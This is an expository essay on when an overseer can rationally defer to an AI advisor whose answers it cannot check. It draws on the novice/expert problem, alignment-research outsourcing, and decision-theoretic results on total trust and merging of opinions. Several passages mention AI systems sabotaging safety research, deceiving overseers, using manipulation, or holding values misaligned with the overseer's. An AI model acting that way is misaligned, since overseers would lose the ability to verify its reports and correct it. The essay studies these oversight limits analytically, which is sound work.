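# Deferring to an AI advisor whose answers cannot be checked

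## Why useful advice is hard to check

People often act on advice they could not have worked out for themselves. A patient takes the drug a doctor prescribes, and a minister acts on a forecast that nobody in the ministry could have produced. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give such advice in medicine, software and scientific research. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a paper on the theory of knowledge, starts from the observation that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, and examines when it is rational to defer to AI. These systems are most useful on hard questions, where the person taking the advice will struggle to tell whether it is good.

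From here on, the advisor is the AI system or person that supplies an answer, forecast or recommendation, and the overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to act on it. To defer is to act on the advisor's judgment in place of one's own. Verification is any procedure that gives the overseer evidence of correctness that does not rely on the advisor's word. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the advisor.

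### The argument and its weak premise

In its shortest form the argument runs:

1. Advice has value only if it improves a decision.
2. Advice improves a decision only where the overseer does not already know the answer.
3. Checking an answer requires knowing the answer.
4. So the overseer cannot check valuable advice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premises 1 and 2 need only small changes, which don't weaken the argument much. Advice that confirms what the overseer already believed can still have value, since it may justify staking more on the decision. Knowledge also comes in degrees. An overseer who is right six times in ten can gain from an advisor who is right nine times in ten.

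Premise 3 is the weak one because it does not specify when the overseer must know the answer. If it means before the check, it is false. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, uses the example of a maze. Finding a way through may take a long time, but anyone can trace a path that an AI system has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a reported software bug takes much less work than finding it. If premise 3 means only that the overseer knows the answer after the check, it is true but does not support the conclusion, because the overseer has both learned something from the advice and verified it.

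This does not refute the argument, because many answers are harder to check than a path through a maze. Even with a maze, the quick check can confirm that a drawn path works, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that no other path exists. Fok and Weld add that many AI explanations, such as a list of the features that weighed most in a decision, do not let a person verify the recommendation. Complexity theory studies problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For other problems, premise 3 can be nearly true.

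### Four ways an answer can be out of reach

"The overseer cannot learn the answer" may mean that the overseer can never learn it, cannot learn it yet, would have to give up too much to learn it, or needs help to learn it.

Some questions remain unanswered even after the outcome is known. In an example from the discussion beneath Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), an online essay on how hard verification is, a hundred workers each build one part of a product, and its only launch fails. The worker who built one connector may be unable to find out, even in hindsight, whether that connector was at fault. Public policy has similar cases. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), points to the 2008 recession, for which researchers have estimated at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths.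 Other evidence indicates that total mortality tends to fall in recessions, and nobody has reconciled these findings.

Other answers can be checked, but only after a delay. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considers the statement that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but an ordinary person in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that in many fields where AI gives advice, feedback on decisions comes late or never. Sometimes waiting for the answer is dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), discuss how to judge whether an advanced AI system is safe to release. The system's developers cannot put it where it could do serious harm and watch what happens,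 because a disaster would reveal the answer too late to help them decide.

Advice can be too expensive to check, as in Levy's example of a car mechanic. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Finding out would require assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random. Wentworth believes that most household goods are like this, and that investigating almost any of them deeply would reveal flaws that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. A reader replied that they had mostly discovered merits when they learned more about popular products. Neither offered a count, so it is unclear how common such hidden flaws are.

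The maze and the software bug belong to the last kind, in which the overseer can learn the answer with help. But the help may come from the party whose reliability is in doubt. In Leike's version, a second model points out possible bugs in the first model's code, and the human only has to judge whether each reported bug is real.

### From Plato's doctor to the novice/expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who understood what knowledge is, but knew no medicine, could tell a true doctor from a pretender. The examiner would have to ask whether the doctor's statements about health and disease are true and the treatments right, and only another doctor can judge that. An examiner who knows no medicine will fail, because a person can distinguish only a "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation). Socrates is in effect applying premise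 3 to people, since he argues that a person must have knowledge to recognize it.

Goldman gave the problem its modern form and called it the novice/expert problem. A layperson faces two experts who disagree, has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. Levy worked through the same list and found that, in any lasting dispute, a novice needs the expertise they lack to use any of these sources.

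Their disagreement is easier to judge if we specify whether the overseer is checking the answer, the argument for it, the advisor's record, or the advisor's motives. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. The answer and the argument are outputs, while the record and the motives are evidence about the process.

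When people can check an answer, that is the most direct way to judge it. If a technician recommends a repair and the air conditioner then runs, the customer can tell that the repair worked without understanding refrigeration.

Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener might assess an expert's argument. The listener might follow it and see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, but a novice can seldom do this. Or the listener might judge the performance. If one expert rebuts every point and the rival never manages a rebuttal, the novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warned that polish can mislead here, and Levy goes further, arguing that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who lacks that skill and preparation. Training can make this problem worse for AI advisors. Developers train many systems on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue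 that, on questions where human judgment is systematically flawed, the errors that remain will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence. Someone who repeatedly makes statements that a novice cannot assess at the time, but that everyone can later see are true, must have some way of knowing. Luck is a poor explanation when there are very many possible answers, as there were for the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Levy objects that in lasting disputes the parties also disagree about the track record. Where the record is clear, the dispute tends not to last, so "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This objection is strong for climate change, where interested parties work to obscure the evidence. It is weaker for an AI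 advisor, because the overseer can set questions whose answers are already known and score the results, although the resulting record covers only questions that somebody could score.

On motives, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Levy replies that scientists on every side want grants and prestige, and that judging which motives distort conclusions more takes knowledge of the field. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but comparable evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. Bowkis and colleagues expect that even an AI system that is not trying to sabotage anything will produce research with errors that nobody detects.

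Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the experts those universities endorse, while someone who starts with worse sources will apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up worse informed. He would give up on the novice/expert problem and instead change people's surroundings to make reliable sources easier to recognize. In a footnote, he allows that judging between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever the rival experts agree about. An overseer with two advisors who disagree might therefore be able to make a check that an overseer with only one could not.

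### Outsourcing research to an AI

The same worry entered the AI debate through alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Many people in the field hope to hand much of that work to AI. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert cannot make her see that the request is incoherent. Wentworth expects that when people hand over thinking they could not do themselves, the main obstacle will be their own ignorance rather than the advisor's lack of skill.

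Wentworth argues that clients who do not understand a field do not know what to ask for. They also cannot tell a real expert from a confident fool, so they cannot choose an expert or train an AI system to become one by rewarding its better answers. Finally, they do not notice when the result is bad, so they cannot learn by trial and error. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports that it is merely predicting what text would come next. The manager is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. The manager has mistaken a check of the model's motives for a check of its answer. Wentworth thinks better software interfaces help only a little, because their designers need to know which mistakes to guard against. The essay's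 remedy is for overseers to learn more about the subject themselves, and even partial knowledge should help.

Readers objected that this argument would also count against the everyday outsourcing of thinking, which makes up most office work and succeeds because being confident that work is correct is often easier than doing it. Wentworth replied that outsourcing by non-experts mostly succeeds because the product is standardized and other experts can tell when a colleague is doing it badly. A later reviewer, writing beneath Wentworth's essay, argued that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. Otherwise, the reviewer said, a person with a true solution to alignment would convince no more people than a person with a false one, and this is not what happens. The reviewer still attached conditions: small steps, long reflection on each proposal, and strong guards against deception, which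 nobody yet knows how to build.

Checking can be easier than inventing and still be too hard for an overseer, and much of this exchange depends on that distinction. Readers of Wentworth's 2024 essay raised it against him, since he had taken his opponents to believe that verification is generally easy. The distinction also weakens his opponents' case, because a proof that checking takes less work than inventing doesn't show that the overseer can do that work. Another reader of the essay divided hard-to-check outputs into those the reviewer knows are unclear, and can reject or ask to have explained, and those the reviewer feels sure about despite having missed a flaw. Trial and error fails only on the second kind, so the dispute is largely about how common they are.

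Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the most careful recent case for pessimism. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since anyone can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks become dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an ether carried light, until the experiments of 1887 and then special relativity overturned the idea. Most sciences survive such errors because later work exposes them. In alignment research, that correction may come too late, because an assessment that wrongly declares a dangerous system safe can lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

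Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects evaluation to be harder when humans can test the research only by thinking about it, and he would use automated empirical work to improve the methods for evaluating such research. The evidence so far comes from research that is easier to evaluate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

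### What a check is worth

Checks differ in the resources they take and how well they detect bad advice, so the overseer needs a way to decide whether one is worth doing. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 and a wrong one 0. The overseer alone decides correctly 60% of the time. A good advisor is right 90% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the overseer assigns probability *q* to the advisor being bad. Deciding alone is then worth 60 on average, and deferring without a check is worth 90(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 90 − 70*q*.

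The overseer could also run a check that lowers the payoff by 10 and exposes every bad advisor. The overseer defers if the advisor passes and otherwise decides alone. The expected payoff is then 90(1 − *q*) + 60*q* − 10, or 80 − 30*q*.

| Probability that the advisor is bad (*q*) | Defer unchecked | Check first | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83 | 77 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 60 |
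| 0.40 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.67 | 43 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 34 | 56 | 60 |

The overseer does best to defer without checking when *q* is below 0.25, to check when *q* is between 0.25 and about 0.67, and to ignore the advisor when *q* is higher. So it can be reasonable to skip a check even if it works perfectly. Decision theory has a precise condition, called total trust, under which it is rational for an overseer to defer without any check.

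If checking uses up 30 units of payoff, the whole of a good advisor's advantage over the overseer, the expected payoff is 60 − 30*q*, where *q* is the probability that the advisor is bad. That is less than the payoff from deciding alone unless the advisor is certain to be good, in which case there is nothing to check. The check is not worthwhile if it uses up more than about 17 units, because that is the most it can add. It adds that much only at *q* = 3/7, where the overseer is indifferent between deferring unchecked and deciding alone. An unreliable check may not be worthwhile even if it uses up less. One that uses up 10 units but catches only half of the bad advisors gives an expected payoff of 80 − 50*q*. This beats unchecked deference only when *q* is above 0.5 and beats deciding alone only when *q* is below 0.4, so the overseer should never use it.

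### Probabilities, updating and log loss

The decision in this example depends on *q*, which the overseer can update on new evidence using Bayes' rule. The overseer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the overseer starts at *q* = 0.4 and then learns that the advisor got one question right. A bad advisor had a 20% chance of that and a good one 90%, so the new *q* is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 0.13, and the overseer should now defer without checking. If the answer had been wrong, *q* would have risen to about 0.84, and the overseer should decide alone. The calculation assumes that the advisor is as reliable on the next question as on the one already checked.

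Bayes' rule also limits how much a second opinion can add. Suppose an expert endorses a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 81. If the second expert copies the first, the factor stays at 9. Goldman proved more generally that once one expert has endorsed a claim, another's agreement adds support only if that agreement was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. AI advisors that share training data and internal parameters may often fail this condition. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that all find a new system safe but rest on the same unrecognized assumption. Anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

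Much of the theory concerns long runs of outcomes, so it assigns probabilities to whole sequences. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the sequence right, right, wrong has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a good advisor and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a bad one. An overseer who starts with *q* = 0.4 gives the sequence probability 0.6 × 0.081 + 0.4 × 0.032 = 0.0614. After seeing the sequence, the overseer lowers *q* to about 0.21.

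Log loss scores forecasts of this kind by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. For a forecast of 50%, the loss is one bit whether or not the event occurs. For a forecast of 90%, it is 0.15 bits if the event occurs and 3.32 if it does not. Losses add up over a sequence, so if the advisor is right, right, then wrong, a forecaster who was sure that the advisor was good loses 3.63 bits in total, and one who was sure that the advisor was bad loses 4.97. Each bit of difference between two hypotheses doubles the odds in favor of the one with the smaller loss, so comparing hypotheses by log loss is equivalent to updating their odds by Bayes' rule. A forecaster who gave probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there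 whatever the evidence.

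## When it is rational to defer without checking

An overseer who defers without checking can rely only on their existing beliefs about the advisor. In the cost-of-checking example, those beliefs consisted of one number, the probability that the advisor was bad. Real advisors give estimates on many questions, and an overseer may have to decide whether to follow those estimates before hearing them. Decision theorists have tried to work out how the overseer's opinions must relate to the advisor's for it to be rational to defer in advance.

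### Experts who doubt themselves

The traditional answer is what philosophers call Reflection, the principle that someone who learns an expert's probability for something should adopt it. If a doctor gives a treatment a 70% chance of working, a patient who regards the doctor as an expert should also give it 70%. If π stands for the overseer's probabilities and *P* for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, Reflection requires that π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ for every set of probabilities ρ the expert might hold.

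Reflection works if experts are certain of their own expertise, but breaks down if they are not. Suppose Alice wants to defer to the expert, who is either Bob or Carol, and she does not know which. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that he is the expert and a 20% chance that Carol is. If Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, the laws of probability require her to assign 100% to his being the expert, but Reflection requires her to adopt all of Bob's probabilities, including his 80%. She cannot do both, so she cannot satisfy Reflection while she thinks that Bob might be the expert. Yet Bob's doubts hardly make him a bad advisor. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call experts like Bob modest and look for a principle that allows people to defer to them.

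An earlier repair, New Reflection, has Alice adopt the opinions that Bob would hold if he learned that he was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues show that it permits deference to someone who is always wrong. In their example, the true state of the world is either *a* or *b*, and Alice gives each a 50% chance. Bob, the expert, gives whichever state is true only a 20% chance. If he learned that his opinions were the expert's, he could work out the true state from them. New Reflection concerns only the opinions he would then hold, so Alice can satisfy it while knowing that his actual advice will point the wrong way.

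### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues instead define deference in terms of decisions. An overseer defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, the overseer expects to do at least as well by basing it on the expert's probabilities as by choosing alone. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. For now, the expert is assumed to choose with the overseer's goals in mind.

They prove that this willingness to hand over every decision is equivalent to total trust. An overseer totally trusts an expert if, whenever the overseer learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, the overseer's own estimate is also at least *t*. In symbols, E<sub>π</sub>(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t* for every quantity *X* and threshold *t*, where E(*X*) is the expert's estimate and E<sub>π</sub> the overseer's. The quantity might be next week's rainfall or the return on an investment. Probabilities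 are a special case, since the probability of an event is the estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

One half of the proof shows that any failure of total trust produces some decision that the overseer should not hand over. Suppose total trust fails because, on learning that the advisor expects a project to return at least 100, the overseer would expect it to return only 90. Suppose also that the choice is between the project and a sure payment just under 100. The advisor will choose the project whenever its estimate is at least 100, and in those cases the overseer expects to end up with 90. The overseer would therefore do better to take the sure payment every time.

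*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which total trust holds. There are again two possible states, and the overseer gives each a 50% chance. A bet on the true state wins 1 and a bet on the false one loses 1.

| True state | Advisor's probability for *a* | Advisor's probability for *b* | Advisor's expected payoff from betting on *a* | Advisor's expected payoff from betting on *b* | Advisor's choice |
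|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | *a* |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | *b* |

An overseer who chooses alone has an expected payoff of 0, while one who delegates is sure to win 1. This advisor is modest because in state *a* it gives a 20% probability to state *b*, where its own probabilities would be different. Reflection therefore fails. An overseer who learned that the advisor gave a probability of 0.8 to *a* would become certain of *a*, whereas Reflection requires a probability of 0.8. Total trust allows this because it requires only that the overseer's probability be at least 0.8.

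The condition has to cover every quantity because trusting an advisor's probabilities is not enough. The 2021 paper gives a counterexample to Dorst's earlier conjecture that it would be enough if the overseer also trusted the advisor's conditional probabilities. The example has three possible states, to which the overseer assigns 17%, 56% and 27%, and the overseer trusts the advisor on the probability of every event. The advisor is offered a bet that wins 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The bet is good under all three sets of probabilities that the advisor might hold, but the overseer expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The overseer therefore knows in advance that the advisor will accept, and would rather decline.

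An overseer who totally trusts an advisor must already hold opinions that are an average of those the advisor might turn out to hold. If a minister thinks a policy will fail but is sure that an AI advisor will predict success, the minister does not totally trust the advisor. A minister who did would already expect the policy to succeed before asking.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the advisor's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number, so they have no incentive to misreport it. Squared error qualifies, as does log loss for probabilities.

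The word "every" matters because an advisor can be better on one measure and still be unsafe to follow on some decisions. In another of the paper's examples, the overseer gives an event a 40% chance and thinks the advisor is equally likely to agree or to estimate 90%. The overseer expects a mean squared error of 0.165 from the advisor, compared with 0.24 from their own estimate. But if the advisor estimated 90%, the overseer would put the chance at only 80%. Suppose a bet costs 85 and pays 100 if the event happens. An advisor that estimates 90% will take the bet, and the overseer expects to lose 5 each time it does.

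### Advisors with aims of their own

An AI advisor may not share the overseer's goals. Herrmann and colleagues analyze delegation in terms of how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and which problems and options it has access to (its reach). Many people already accept some mismatch in values when they hire financial advisors whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisors know more about investing.

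Their main theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. Under these assumptions, the overseer should be willing to delegate every decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would bring the two into near-complete agreement. If the overseer would prefer one action to another after learning them, the agent must prefer it too. And if the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, the overseer must, after learning them, think it at least as likely.

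The reason is similar to the one for total trust. If the overseer would still rank two actions differently from the agent after learning what the agent was like, the overseer could face a choice between those actions that it would want to make itself. The theorem does not require the two to agree beforehand, so the agent may know far more than the overseer. But it rules out general delegation to an agent whose priorities would still differ from the overseer's after a full explanation. The result also assumes that both parties maximize expected utility, which AI systems built on neural networks may not do. Herrmann and colleagues think opaque systems with less orderly preferences would only make the problem harder.

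For one kind of decision, the calculation can favor deferring to a misaligned agent, but it doesn't always. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, for an expected payoff of 2, or leave it closed and get 0. She can also let Bob decide after he learns one amount that is not in the box. If Bob wanted what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed only when −5 and 3 remained possible, and her expected payoff would rise to 2.33. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes she would want closed and leaves closed some she would want opened, which reduces her expected payoff to about 1.92. Bob's knowledge would raise Alice's expected payoff by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

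In this example, whether Alice should delegate depends on how much Bob's valuation differs from hers. If the difference had been less than 1 in either direction, he would have made the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, and she should have delegated. Misalignment harms the overseer only when it changes what the agent does. A moderate difference in values may never change the agent's choices over a narrow range of decisions, but even a slight difference eventually will over all possible decisions.

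An agent's access to options can matter as much as its knowledge. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and is equally likely to face each. If she leaves the last one closed, she can expect 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also has access to two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face each of the five, he can expect 1.9, so Alice would gain from delegating to him even if he kept a fee of 1. Wider access can also do harm, because an AI agent may have options that its overseer lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may enter high-stakes negotiations that the overseer would never have faced. An overseer who considers only how well the agent would handle familiar problems will miss these gains and harms.

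### Trust on one subject

People rarely want to defer on every decision. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, someone might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Local trust applies the condition for total trust to particular quantities, in both directions. If the overseer learns that the advisor's estimate is at least *t*, the overseer's own estimate must then be at least *t*, and if the advisor's is at most *t*, the overseer's must be too. The equivalence between trust and expected accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so an overseer can have reason to trust an advisor's rainfall estimates even if its other opinions are poor.

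Local trust requires much less agreement, as Herrmann and colleagues show with a bet on rain. The bet costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains, and the overseer must decide whether to delegate the choice to an agent before learning *x*. The overseer thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent's probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the overseer considers the agent extremely underconfident, believing that rain is certain if that probability is 0.6 and impossible if it is 0.4. Both would accept the bet when *x* is below 0.4 and decline it when *x* is above 0.6. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the overseer expects the agent to accept exactly when it is going to rain. By the overseer's lights, delegating is therefore never worse than deciding alone and is sometimes better. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 on average, while deciding alone is worth nothing.

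The overseer still disagrees with the agent about many individual bets. If the price is 0.9 and the agent's probability turns out to be 0.6, the agent will decline the bet, even though the overseer would be certain of winning it after learning that probability. This is consistent with the theorem on delegating everything, because the overseer has delegated only bets on rain.

Overconfident advisors can also earn local trust. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are reliable except that the overseer expects rain only 70% of the time when the forecast is 75%. For every five forecasts of 75%, there is one of 100%, which is always right. If the overseer learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, their probability of rain is (5 × 0.70 + 1 × 1.00) / 6, or 0.75, which is just high enough. An overseer who must choose whether to defer before seeing the forecast should defer, but one who can see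 it first would do better to read 75% as 70%. An overseer may therefore have useful knowledge to add even when the advisor is better informed.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* describes AI Preemptionism, the view that the output of a recognized and reliable AI authority should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument for this view, the track-record argument, is that if the AI is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's judgment will tend to make the result worse.

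The advisor and overseer from the cost-of-checking example show how strong this argument is. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are initially equally likely, the advisor is right 90% of the time, the overseer is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree 42% of the time, and in those cases the odds are six to one that the advisor is right. An overseer who overrides the advisor in a random half of these disagreements will be right only 75% of the time overall. Weighing the two opinions correctly would give the same answers as following the advisor and would change only the overseer's confidence, to about 93% when they agree and 86% when they disagree.

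Lange still rejects preemptionism, for three reasons. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and users impressed by an opaque system's record may wrongly assume that it has. Second, deference can trap people in a corrupt community of belief. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it lacks the hesitation and accessible reasoning that help people notice when a human authority has gone wrong. This is truer of an image classifier than of a current language model, which can express doubt and offer reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Third, a doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis sets aside medical reasons without getting others to replace them.

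Lange instead defends a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason to be weighed with the user's own. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits that deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
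- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is the best answer to the track-record argument. In the example above, the overseer should override the advisor only if further evidence favors the overseer's answer by more than six to one. Knowing about an allergy missing from the patient's file may be evidence that strong, but a doctor's vague feeling that the AI is wrong is not. Decision theory supports this distinction. When Reflection holds, replacing one's own opinion with the expert's loses nothing, because the updated opinion is identical to the expert's. When only total trust holds, as in the rain bet, an overseer who can hear the advisor's estimate first may do better by combining it with what they already know.

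Weighing the evidence in this way is hard for the user. To apply the last condition, they need some idea of what the system took into account, and to apply the others they need evidence of where and how often it fails. Lange concedes that few current AI systems would easily meet the requirements for authority. The closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question anomalous results.

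### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers doubt that the comparison with human experts is sound. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and opposes the view that their accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticizes the argument that it is reasonable to trust an opaque AI system because laypeople already trust specialists whose reasoning is just as opaque to them. Boisseau disputes that this shared opacity justifies the same blind trust in both.

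Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of thing that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Which label is right matters little for the decision to delegate. Dorst and colleagues use "expert" for anything whose probabilities deserve deference, including objective chances and a person's own evidence, neither of which has beliefs or training. Boisseau's objection has more bearing on what justifies trust. People reasonably trust some opaque experts, but that does not make opacity a reason for trust, and whatever else supports their trust in a human specialist may be missing for an AI system.

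Total trust does not specify those grounds, because it is a condition on the overseer's own beliefs, including their beliefs about how the advisor's opinions vary with the truth. In the two-state example, the overseer assumed that the advisor would favor whichever state was true. If the advisor instead always favored the false state, an overseer with the same assumption would still satisfy total trust and delegate just as willingly, but would lose every bet. The theorems establish what an overseer must believe for deference to be rational, but not how to get good evidence for that belief. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly and observing the results, but they note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

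## Shared data and the merging of opinions

An overseer can look for evidence about an advisor by comparing its forecasts with what happens. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters who watch the same stream of outcomes and update on it by Bayes' rule will come to agree in their forecasts, under one condition on their starting opinions. This convergence is called the merging of opinions. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, note that Bayesians have used such results to answer the complaint that personal probabilities are subjective, since initial differences fade as evidence accumulates. Merging also limits how long an advisor can be useful to an overseer who sees the same outcomes, because the overseer gains nothing by asking once their forecasts agree.

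### A coin that may be biased

An advisor claims that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The overseer assigns a probability of 0.01 to this claim and 0.99 to the coin being fair. A head is 1.8 times as likely under the advisor's claim as under a fair coin, so each head multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2. In bits, a head adds 0.85 and a tail subtracts 2.32. If the advisor is right, each toss adds an average of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits, of evidence for the claim. The overseer began at odds of 99 to 1 against, which is 6.63 bits, so the odds should be about even after 13 tosses.

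The table shows a run in which exactly nine of every ten tosses are heads. The last column gives the overseer's total log loss minus the advisor's.

| Tosses | Heads | Overseer's probability for the claim | Overseer's probability of heads on the next toss | Overseer's extra log loss so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.504 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 4.84 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 6.56 |
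| 30 | 27 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 6.64 |

The extra loss stops growing because the overseer's probability for any sequence of tosses is at least a hundredth of the advisor's. The overseer's total loss can therefore exceed the advisor's by at most log<sub>2</sub>(100), or 6.64 bits, however many tosses there are and however they land. If the advisor is right, someone who ignored the claim and kept forecasting 50% would lose about 531 bits more than the advisor over 1,000 tosses.

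The overseer risks very little by giving the claim some weight. If the coin is fair, each toss yields an average of 0.74 bits of evidence against the claim, and the overseer's total loss is never more than 0.02 bits above that of someone who was always sure the coin was fair.

### The theorem

Let *P* now stand for the overseer's probabilities and *Q* for the advisor's. Both cover every event in an endless sequence of outcomes, including events that no finite number of outcomes can settle, such as the long-run share of heads being 90%. *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P* if every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*, which means the overseer has not ruled out anything the advisor considers possible.

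After *n* outcomes, let *d<sub>n</sub>* be the largest gap between their updated probabilities for any event *A*:

*d<sub>n</sub>* = sup<sub>*A*</sub> | *P*(*A* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*) − *Q*(*A* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*) |

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P*, then *d<sub>n</sub>* tends to zero with *Q*-probability one. A small *d<sub>n</sub>* means that the two nearly agree about everything that could happen from then on, not just about the next toss. In the coin example, *d<sub>n</sub>* equals the probability the overseer still assigns to the coin being fair. It falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.71 after 10 tosses, 0.06 after 20 and 0.002 after 30.

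The words "with *Q*-probability one" mean that the advisor is certain the two will come to agree, but the overseer may not be. If the coin is fair, the overseer will become sure of that while the advisor goes on forecasting 90%, and they will never agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, gives a similar example. One person is sure that a coin favors tails but doesn't know by how much, and another thinks any bias is possible. Their opinions merge if the coin does favor tails, but if it favors heads, *d<sub>n</sub>* tends to one, its largest possible value. Both people can be certain that they will agree only if neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

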